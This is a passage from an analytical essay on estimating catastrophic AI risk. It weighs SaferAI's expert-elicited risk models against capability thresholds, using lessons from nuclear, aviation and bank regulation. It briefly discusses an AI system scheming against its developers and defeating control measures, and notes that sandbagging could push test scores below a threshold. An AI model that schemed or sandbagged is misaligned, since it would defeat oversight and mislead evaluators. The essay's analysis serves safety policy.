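Explicit assumptions also let outsiders object to something specific. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that risk studies of US reactors assumed that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. It could not have been so precise if the studies had only stated that the plants were safe. Reviewers may still check the individual numbers without questioning how the analysts combined them. A diagram like SaferAI's partly addresses this because it lets anyone see which links the analysts left out. Settling disputes over assumptions is a harder problem, because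 critics of the reactor studies could appeal to years of plant records, and AI has few similar records.

Risk models are also useful for comparing safeguards. Suppose a filter halves the chance that an attack succeeds, while vetting customers cuts the number of attackers by 30%. If harm is the product of these factors, the filter leaves 50% of the original harm and vetting leaves 70%. The filter is better even if the estimated number of attackers is wrong by a factor of ten, because the error scales both results equally. But the comparison doesn't show whether the filter is good enough, and it can fail if attackers adapt, for instance by switching to a competitor's model when a filter blocks them. An analyst can add a factor for switching but then has to guess its value.

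The remaining advantage concerns who defines acceptable risk, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. A risk limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, and leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to comply. But a legislature could also set a capability threshold in advance, and enforcing it would not require a risk estimate.

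Regulators elsewhere also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators also worked out how much benefit should outweigh one death, using aviation companies' revenues to measure benefit. That method would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. One reply is that companies already make these trade-offs without telling anyone, which seems to me a strong reason for the public to set the limit. But a public limit achieves little if the company can choose which risk estimate to compare with it.

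### Reactors before and after 1975

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor wrote many of their early rules without numerical estimates of risk. The NRC says, in an explanation reproduced by the University of Idaho, that the rules came mainly from experience, test results and expert judgement. They relied on engineering margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause a disaster). Designers had to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe.

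For years, officials could argue that physical barriers would contain the radioactivity from even the worst nuclear accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Officials then had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely, which required an estimate of its probability.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, started a study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. One adviser wondered whether they dared to attempt it before they knew how. About 60 people worked on it over three years and produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. The analysts examined two plants in detail, including Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016) is the NRC's own history of the study.

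The analysts used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and traces the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves, power cuts and human errors that could cause it. To use invented figures, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that branch contributes one meltdown in 100,000 years. The analysts added up the branches in the study and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years on average.

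The executive summary compared serious reactor accidents with meteor strikes, and supporters of nuclear power widely repeated the comparison. Critics attacked the numbers and the way the summary presented them, so the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported on September 7, 1978. The group approved of the basic method and wanted the NRC to use it more. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were sparse, and the analysts had struggled to account for single causes that disable several systems at once.

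The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response on January 18. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and accepted the group's criticism of the absolute risk values. According to *Friday January 19, 1979*, a digest of that day's news, the NRC no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It kept the method, but told its staff to write detailed procedures by June 30 for using risk assessment properly, and to review past and pending licensing decisions.

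Four days later, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, told his fellow commissioners that they should long ago have prepared a brief public statement of the basis on which the NRC issued licences. The NRC could withdraw its support for the study's risk estimate without closing every plant because the older rules on margins and barriers still applied. An AI regulator that relied on a risk estimate alone would have no other basis for its decisions if it had to withdraw support for that estimate.

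About ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring WASH-1400's reputation.

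The accident supported the study's ranking of causes, but gave little support to its estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time, though one accident cannot refute a probability. Worldwide, reactors have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down: one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although the designs differ and the three at Fukushima had a common cause.

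The NRC took years to turn risk assessment into safety goals. In February 1984 it issued a draft guide on the subject and was still seeking comments on how regulators might use risk assessment results. In 1986 it adopted a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident. It also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe core damage. As Koessler and colleagues note, the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. The goals supplement the older rules.

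Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found a similar mixture in all five. Each industry uses firm requirements to rule out certain events and probabilities to manage the rest. They recommend the same for AI but concede that firm guarantees are difficult, because a model's internal workings emerge from training and its developers have no full description of them.

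Nuclear analysts had never observed a meltdown in a large power reactor, but they had failure records for pumps and valves, and drawings that showed how the parts connected. SaferAI has an expert's guess where a nuclear analyst would have a pump's record. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes the same comparison. Reliability engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of the processes they study, while AI developers have benchmarks. (MIRI is a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

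Risk estimates for AI also have to account for attackers who look for ways around the safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise with valve failures. Reactors run for decades, so analysts can correct their estimates as experience accumulates, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Using risk assessment to rank the causes of harm may therefore carry over to AI better than using it to estimate absolute risk.

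### Aircraft and the Space Shuttle

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each possible catastrophic failure came from accident statistics, as European guidance on certifying aircraft explains. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but the accident rates came from records. Nobody could derive a limit for AI-enabled pandemics this way, because there are no comparable records.

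Engineers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they rely on redundancy. Suppose three flight computers each fail once in 1,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. Now suppose one failure in 100 comes from a software error that disables all three. The probability becomes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

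The calculations also depend on assumptions about how people will act. Boeing's assessment of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if it activated by mistake. When it did so in 2018 and again in 2019, the crews faced several alarms at once, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

NASA's institutional needs seem to have shaped its managers' estimate of Shuttle risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, or about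 1 in every 68 flights.

The managers' number did not come from a detailed model that anyone could check, so the episode partly supports probabilistic risk assessment. NASA later adopted the method, and its retrospective analysis put the risk on the earliest flights at around 1 in 10. MIRI gives a threshold of 1 in 270 per mission for NASA's crewed flights today, and an actual failure rate for crewed launches of nearly 1%. NASA's record is therefore worse than its own limit, despite its many engineers and decades of flight data.

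### Many narrow questions or one direct question

When SaferAI presented its method online, Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, questioned whether multiplying so many estimates was worthwhile. He guessed that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI system in full and asked how much damage it would cause in a year, instead of asking about each step of an attack. He thought this was especially likely when experts knew much more about a system than its benchmark scores. He did not find such scores very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview.

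Jakub Krys, replying for SaferAI, said that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and that a group could agree on the answers more easily. He cited studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that narrow questions produce better estimates, but admitted that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of risk model. He added that a single figure for total damage would not show which step of the attack deserved attention.

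Roger thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have hidden this by choosing the formula themselves. Krys answered that the experts might instead disagree about the total because they are imagining different attacks, which a precise question prevents. He conceded that letting them imagine different attacks might have an advantage, since averaging their answers would also average over their assumptions, but SaferAI had not tested this.

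The most important disagreement was about what a fixed formula leaves out. If AI makes attacks very profitable, more criminals will join in. Victims will spend more on security as their losses grow, and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. Roger called these crucial considerations, meaning that each could greatly change the total. An expert who estimates the total directly can take them into account. Krys agreed that treating the world as static was probably the method's biggest drawback, but he was not confident that direct estimates would account for such changes any better.

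I find Krys's argument more persuasive for estimating the separate steps, which an operator needs when deciding which safeguard to build. For estimating total damage, I find Roger's more persuasive. An operator comparing total damage with a limit needs the considerations that the formula omits, and it isn't obvious that experts lose accuracy by thinking about them together. SaferAI could compare the two approaches with little extra work by adding a direct question about total damage to the end of its existing survey. If the experts' direct answers were ten times the product of their narrow ones, the formula would probably be missing something. Krys said that SaferAI would like to use both approaches and check one against the other, but had lacked the time, and the money to pay the experts.

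Multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of steps can also make the total misleadingly low, because the calculation may leave out other routes to the same disaster. If a disaster needs six things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If there are three independent chains like this and any one is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 60%. Erik Jenner raised this objection to a survey-based estimate of the risk of AI takeover, arguing that the same survey would give much higher probabilities if its model allowed for several routes to disaster.

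Roger suggested a less formal option, in which a capable group such as METR could do its best without structured elicitation or an explicit risk model. He expects decisions about AI safety to look more like decisions in wartime than like risk assessments for nuclear plants, because the systems are complex, there are adversaries, and there may be no safe option. In the Second World War, submarines sank about 4% of the tonnage in convoys and 20% of the tonnage sailing alone, yet American admirals took months after the United States entered the war to appreciate the difference. He suggests that AI companies should say more in their risk reports about how much feedback they will get on their assumptions before it is too late. That would help an operator judge how much harm an error in the estimate could do.

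### When the errors move together

A product of uncertain factors is more uncertain than any of them, and how much more depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose that an estimate multiplies five factors and that each could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel. They add like the sides of a right-angled triangle on a logarithmic scale, so the product is uncertain by a factor of

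3^√5 ≈ 12.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, all five factors are too high or too low together. The product is then uncertain by a factor of

3⁵ = 243.

For a correlation of *r* between every pair of factors, the exponent is √(5 + 20*r*). The table also gives the ratio of the mean to the median, because a regulator who cares about expected harm needs the mean. The table assumes that each factor has a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and that the factor of 3 covers 90% of the possible values.

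| Correlation between factors | Uncertainty in the product | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 70 | 28 |
| 1 | Factor of 243 | 264 |

If the median is $100 million a year, the range is from about $9 million to $1.2 billion with independent errors, and from $0.4 million to $24 billion with perfectly correlated ones. The bottom row is an extreme, because perfect correlation is unrealistic and probabilities cannot rise above 100%. But a correlation of only 0.2, which few experts would notice in their own answers, more than doubles both the uncertainty and the expected harm.

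SaferAI avoids part of the problem by using only one expert's answers in each simulation run, but otherwise it assumes the factors are independent. Krys explained that analysts could add correlations with a statistical tool called a copula, but experts would have to estimate those too, and poor estimates might make the results worse. Some correlations are also negative. If victims improve their defences when attacks become more common, the true range may be narrower than independence implies.

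Roger gives an example from a different kind of risk, that an AI system schemes, or secretly works against its developers. An analyst might multiply the chance that a system is scheming by the chance that the company's controls fail. But a scheming system is probably more subtle than its developers believed, and whatever went wrong in training may have damaged the controls as well. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 5% and that controls fail in 10% of staged tests. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, but if the controls would fail against 40% of systems that were scheming, the right answer is 2%. The first estimate could therefore be a quarter of the correct figure even if both numbers used to calculate it were accurate.

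### How well experts have forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had reached certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% when they were also assuming that governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and that AI developers protected their models against misuse.

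Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. The institute and the test's developers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey. An operator who relied on the experts' timing would have spent years planning for a 0.3% risk, even though the same experts' answers implied a 1.5% risk once a model matched the virologists.

Forecasters made a similar error in the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks, so picking the best short-term forecasters would not have settled the argument about catastrophe.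 A company should be wary of any risk estimate that includes a forecast of when an ability will arrive, though two misses don't prove that experts always underestimate how fast AI will progress.

The estimate of 1.5% is harder to check than a forecast about capabilities, which evaluators can correct by testing the next model. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 97%. Ten years without one would favor the lower figure only slightly, even though the higher figure implies five times as many epidemics. The virology test result doesn't show that the risk rose fivefold either, since a model that answers laboratory questions well may still be of limited use to a novice doing the lab work.

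### Delay and the temptation to report low numbers

Expert estimates cost little compared with training a frontier model. All nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios would cost $90,000. The eight weeks each scenario takes are a bigger problem when leading developers are only a few months apart. WASH-1400 could take three years because the plants it covered were going to operate for decades.

However, a company doesn't have to repeat the whole process for every model. SaferAI's experts estimated the effect of AI at several levels of ability, so an analyst can enter a new model's benchmark score and get a result almost immediately. This works until a model solves every task in the benchmark, or until experts learn something important about AI that the benchmark doesn't measure. The company then has to consult the experts again, and they may not be available.

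Speed would not help if the company had a reason to distort the estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk creates an incentive to produce low estimates, because the people making them can see how each number would affect the release. They can exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and still appear rigorous.

Small changes to the inputs can greatly change a risk estimate. SaferAI's ransomware calculation multiplies 12 numbers, one for each of nine steps plus the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack. If an analyst lowered each number by a tenth, the total would fall to 0.9¹², or 28%, of its baseline, from $102 million to $29 million. A reviewer would struggle to object to any of the changes, because the experts disagreed by much more than a tenth about most of the numbers.

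Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also give each step towards the harm to a different assessor. For a biological weapon, one person would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps to acquire the material, and others would cover growing, preparing and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily push the overall estimate towards a chosen figure.

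But dividing the steps among experts would conflict with SaferAI's way of handling correlated errors, which requires the same expert to answer every question. If five people each estimate one step, the analysts cannot see whether someone pessimistic about the first step would also be pessimistic about the rest. They would have to estimate the correlation separately or accept a range that is probably too narrow. Dividing the work also would not address the problem of who chooses the scenarios.

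Capability tests create a similar temptation, since a company can make a model look weaker by not trying hard to bring out its abilities. But outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, whereas they can only dispute an estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic, and the company can usually find an expert to defend it.

A regulator can reduce the temptation to understate risk by attaching milder consequences to exceeding the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that an estimate above the limit could oblige a company to notify the regulator or commission further tests from outsiders, instead of automatically blocking the release. Staff would then have less to gain from lowering each factor in the estimate by a tenth, and the outside testers might find out which factors were wrong.

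## Why a simple rule can do better than a detailed model

Sharing the work among several assessors makes a risk estimate harder to manipulate, but honest assessors can still be badly wrong. A detailed model may even be less accurate than a crude rule, because assessors have to estimate more numbers for it. Researchers have tested this on student admissions, investments and bank failures. Whether their results support using thresholds for frontier AI depends on how similar the conditions are.

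### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that researchers could collect many separate samples of data, fit the same method to each sample and compare the predictions with the truth. Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness in the outcome itself, which no method can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, a review of research on rules of thumb, give the standard formula:

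expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose a crude rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a detailed model has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the rule's expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the model's is 9. Doubling the data usually halves the variance, but it does not reduce the bias of a rule that has the wrong form.

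| Amount of data | Error of the crude rule | Error of the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 4 + 1 = 5 | 9 |
| Twice as much | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Four times as much | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 2.25 |

The crude rule is better with the original sample, the two are equally good with twice the data, and the detailed model is clearly better with four times the data. But the crude rule is better with the original sample only if its bias is below √8, or about 2.8. With a bias of 3, its error would be 9 + 1 = 10, which is higher than the detailed model's.

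Gigerenzer and Brighton use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to illustrate how a simple model can predict better than a detailed one. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves matched the sample better, but a fairly simple curve made the best predictions for other days. Very flexible curves predicted worse because they had also matched the noise in the sample. In a second exercise, they chose the true curve themselves and added noise to it. A curve too simple to match the true one still predicted better than a very flexible curve that could have matched it exactly.

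### Equal weights

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people who combine several pieces of evidence often gain little by working out how much weight each deserves. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared three ways of predicting an outcome from several measures: asking human judges, using a regression to find the weights that best fitted past cases, and putting all the measures on the same scale and adding them up. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with what happened, where 1 would be perfect. The regression figures come from cases not used to set the weights.

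| What they predicted | Cases and measures | Judges | Regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Regression predicted best in the study with 78 patients per measure. Equal weights predicted best in the study with nine students per measure and in the last study, which used half its sample, about 18 cases per measure, to set the weights. This fits Dawes's estimate that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per measure before it predicts better than equal weights. The judges predicted worst in every study, although their figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students.

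Equal weights work because experts have already done the most important part by choosing relevant measures and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, keeping only the direction of each measure's effect. On average, these did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression using the features they had recorded did.

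The biopsy study gives some support to Krys, who defended SaferAI's narrow questions against Roger's proposal to ask experts to estimate total damage directly. The doctors were much better at assessing the parts than at combining them. But the study could use regression on 193 survival times to find how the parts combine, whereas SaferAI had to choose its formula without such data.

### One good reason

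A rule can also ignore most of the evidence. Gigerenzer and a colleague proposed a rule called take-the-best for judging which of two things has more of some quantity, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The user checks one cue at a time, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league, starting with the most reliable cue. As soon as a cue favours one city, the user chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues.

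Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 data sets, including one on which of two Chicago high schools would have the higher dropout rate. Regression matched the known cases best but predicted new ones worse, on average, than take-the-best or adding up the cues with equal weights. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. It has an advantage when observations are few and noisy, because it doesn't estimate how the cues depend on one another.

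Simplicity doesn't guarantee low variance, though. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a more elaborate version of itself, because its predictions varied more from sample to sample. Take-the-best also needs past data, because ranking the cues requires knowing how often each one has been right.

### Equal shares in a portfolio

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how an investor should divide money among assets, given their expected returns and how they move together. But he divided his own retirement savings equally. An equal split requires no estimates, whereas his method requires 350 for 25 assets (25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances) and 1,325 for 50 assets.

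*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models, including versions of Markowitz's method designed to reduce estimation error, on seven sets of market data. As Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the procedure, the researchers used ten years of data to choose each model's portfolio for the next month, then moved the window forward by a month and repeated the process. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares on risk-adjusted return or on the amount of trading required.

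DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated, using figures typical of the US stock market, that the Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Waiting for more data wouldn't help investors, because share prices from 250 years ago would describe a very different economy. An analyst working in a changing environment may therefore never have enough relevant data.

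An investor can also choose something in between. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues that models using only limited information, such as how volatile each asset is, are likely to offer a good trade-off. These models leave out the covariances, which make up 300 of the 350 estimates in the example above. So the results are an argument against estimating more than the data can support, but not necessarily against estimating at all.

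### Bank capital before the 2008 crisis

Bank regulators face a decision more like the one in AI safety evaluation, because they set a minimum capital ratio and act when a bank falls below it. A bank's capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. The leverage ratio divides capital by the bank's total assets. The risk-weighted ratio does the same after weighting each asset by how risky it seems, so assets that seem safer count for less.

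Suppose a bank has $100 billion in mortgages and $4 billion in capital, so its leverage ratio is 4%. If its model gives mortgages a risk weight of 20%, its risk-weighted assets are only $20 billion and its risk-weighted capital ratio is 20%, which looks very safe. But a 5% loss on the mortgages would be $5 billion, more than all of the bank's capital.

*The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), argued that regulators had made the risk weights too complicated. The first international agreement, in 1988, had five weights. Later versions let banks use their own models, and a large bank could have several million parameters to estimate. A typical credit risk model used 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis.

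In a sample of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 failed or needed government intervention in the crisis that followed. Their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been lower by 1.2 percentage points on average, a statistically significant difference. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk, was therefore the better guide to which of the world's most complex banks were in danger.

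Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small and regional, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure, but the leverage ratio wasn't. They offer two possible explanations. Small banks' risks may be easier to model. Or, since US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, they may have bought riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would reveal.

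Haldane and Madouros drew random samples of the US banks, fitted models to each sample and predicted failures among the banks outside it. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. The most detailed model used five indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. With samples of 100 banks, it did worse than any one of the five alone, and worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. That isn't surprising, since only about 5% of the banks failed and a sample of 100 would contain about five failures. With samples of 1,000 banks, which would contain about 50 failures, it did better than giving every bank the same chance but still worse than liquidity alone.

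The experiment is good evidence that one indicator can do better than five when failures are rare. It doesn't show why the leverage ratio did badly for small banks, because it compared many indicators with few and didn't test whether banks had responded to the leverage rule by taking more risk.

Haldane and Madouros also simulated share prices from a formula they had chosen. With less than about two years of data, a simpler formula forecast volatility better than the one that generated the prices. The true formula overtook it only with more than 400 years of data.

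*Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a Bank of England paper, reached similar but more guarded conclusions. Simple indicators "often" outperformed complex ones in predicting which banks would fail in the crisis. Simple methods could "sometimes" be better for calculating how much capital a bank needs, especially when data are limited or extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. The paper also tested short decision trees, in which a regulator asks a few yes-or-no questions in order. These did about as well as regression and were easier to explain.

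The two Bank of England studies don't independently confirm each other. Haldane and Madouros drew their analysis of the large banks from early results by Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, who both co-wrote the later paper. Both studies also concern a single crisis, in which many banks failed for related reasons.

### When banks respond to the rule

An obvious weakness of a binding leverage ratio is that a bank can become more dangerous without changing its ratio, for example by swapping $10 billion of government bonds for $10 billion of risky loans. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. Regulators had introduced risk weights to address this weakness in the leverage ratio.

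This also limits what we can conclude from the test on large banks. No international rule on leverage existed before the crisis, so many of those banks had less reason to manage their leverage ratios than their risk-weighted ones. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because regulators were paying more attention to risk-weighted ratios.

In 2010, regulators agreed international rules that kept the risk-weighted ratio as the main requirement and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3% as a backstop. Haldane and Madouros thought the evidence favoured making the leverage ratio the main requirement for the largest banks, but they supported giving the two equal standing because either could be misleading on its own. They also thought 3% was too low. A ratio of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms in the crisis, and protecting the largest banks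 against failure would have taken more than 7%.

The BSA's *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, a response from the trade body for British building societies, supported the leverage ratio only as a cross-check. Its members mostly make low-risk loans, so a high minimum would force them to hold more capital than their risks required. The objection serves the members' interests, but it is correct, because a rule that ignores risk is hardest on firms that take little of it. The response quoted Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, who said that the leverage ratio should prompt questions about errors in the more complex calculations. The ratio is still part of the system, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) discusses how to implement it in a section on bank capital.

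### Few data and a changing environment

Simple rules did best in these studies when data were scarce, when the environment was unstable or hard to predict, and when people already had good reason to think the cue predicted the outcome. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, but neither supports thresholds as strongly as it might seem to.

Data on serious harm from AI are so scarce that SaferAI had to rely on nine experts for its ransomware estimates. The variance in its risk model therefore comes from the choice of experts, not from fitting a regression to the noise in a small sample. Nine other experts might have given very different answers, and the more factors they had to estimate, the further apart the two groups' totals could be. Asking more experts would reduce this variance, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that most experts share.

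A capability threshold avoids much of this variance when the decision is made, but only because somebody has already chosen the cut-off. If that person relied on a few experts' views about which score is dangerous, another group might have chosen a different score. Every operator who applies the threshold then gets the same answer, which makes the threshold look more precise than the judgement behind it.

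The environment is also unstable. Developers release new models every few months, and attackers and defenders change their methods. Old data and estimates are therefore a poor basis for a detailed model, just as centuries of share prices would be for an investor.

But instability favours a simple rule only as long as the cue it relies on still predicts the outcome. A baseball player can catch a ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, but Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that this works only once the ball is high in the air. Earlier in its flight, the player needs a different rule. Similarly, training compute became a poorer guide to models' abilities when developers changed how they train them.

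### Whether the cue tracks the harm

Frontier AI mostly does not meet the third condition. Haldane and Madouros could compare the leverage ratios of 37 banks that got into trouble with those of banks that survived. Researchers have hardly any recorded harms to compare with scores on a test of catastrophic abilities, so they can't check the test in the same way.

Dawes offers a possible way round this. He recommends equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know whether each cue predicts more or less of it. A university deciding whom to admit can't measure a student's lifelong professional fulfilment, but it can reasonably assume that intelligence and past achievement help. Likewise, a model that knows more virology and gives better laboratory advice is presumably more useful to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, other things being equal.

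Knowing the direction is enough to rank models but not to set a threshold. Critics had objected to Dawes that correlations ignore how some mistakes do more harm than others. He replied that a good ranking is what matters, because most social decisions involve choosing the best from a set of options, such as applicants for a fixed number of places. Take-the-best also only compares two things at a time. But an operator deciding whether to release a model has to know whether it is too dangerous, not just whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Haldane and Madouros could suggest a cut-off of 4% or 7% only because they knew which banks had failed.

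People who don't know how reliable their cues are can use another rule. They keep checking cues until two favour the same option, rather than stopping at the first that favours one. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, this works well if the cues take little effort to check. An AI developer could apply it to automated tests but less easily to slow uplift studies. Agreement between two tests means little if both leave out the same practical obstacle, such as the skill needed to grow a virus.

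The statistical case for capability thresholds can be stated as an argument:

1. When data are scarce and conditions change quickly, a detailed model's estimates have a large variance.
2. Frontier AI has few recorded harms and changes quickly.
3. Capability scores track harm closely enough that the bias of a threshold adds less error than the variance of a detailed model.
4. An operator who uses a capability threshold will therefore tend to make smaller errors than one who uses a detailed risk model.

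The third premise is the weakest. In the worked example, the crude rule did better than the detailed model with a bias of 2 and worse with a bias of 3, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a capability threshold. The lack of recorded harm that supports the second premise also makes the third very hard to check. So the evidence from other fields is a good reason to distrust the total from a detailed risk model, but a much weaker reason to trust a threshold.

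One reply is that a threshold doesn't need to be unbiased if it errs towards caution. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but needless safeguards usually do much less damage than a missed catastrophe. A developer could therefore set the cut-off low and accept more false alarms. This helps if the developer knows which way the bias goes. A low cut-off offers little protection if poor elicitation or sandbagging pushes the score below it, or if the danger comes from an ability the test doesn't measure.

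How soon anyone could check the third premise depends on the kind of harm. Even at GovAI's higher estimate, a 0.6% chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist, it would take about 2,500 years on average to observe 15 such epidemics. Ransomware attacks are much more common, so researchers could check whether they succeed more often or do more damage after models with higher hacking scores become available. They would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in policing and companies' defences, and find out which attackers had used which models. But a capability threshold for cybercrime could eventually have a track record like the leverage ratio's in 2012.

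## When a simple criterion misleads because the hazard is poorly understood

Researchers could build a track record for a cybercrime threshold because they know what a ransomware attack looks like and can count the successful ones. Other hazards are harder to define, and in 2025 and 2026 simple criteria failed in four ways. Evaluators could not tell what it meant when a model passed a test. Models did harm before the decision the criterion was meant to inform. Thresholds measured a model's ability when the problem was its behaviour. The danger behind a given score changed as attackers and defenders changed. A probabilistic model would have helped more in some of these cases than in others.

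### A passed test with an unclear meaning

Developers long argued that a model was safe to release because it could not do anything dangerous. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR explained that companies implicitly relied on low scores. A model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. A high score means that the developer needs another argument for safety, but it does not prove that the model could help someone build such a weapon.

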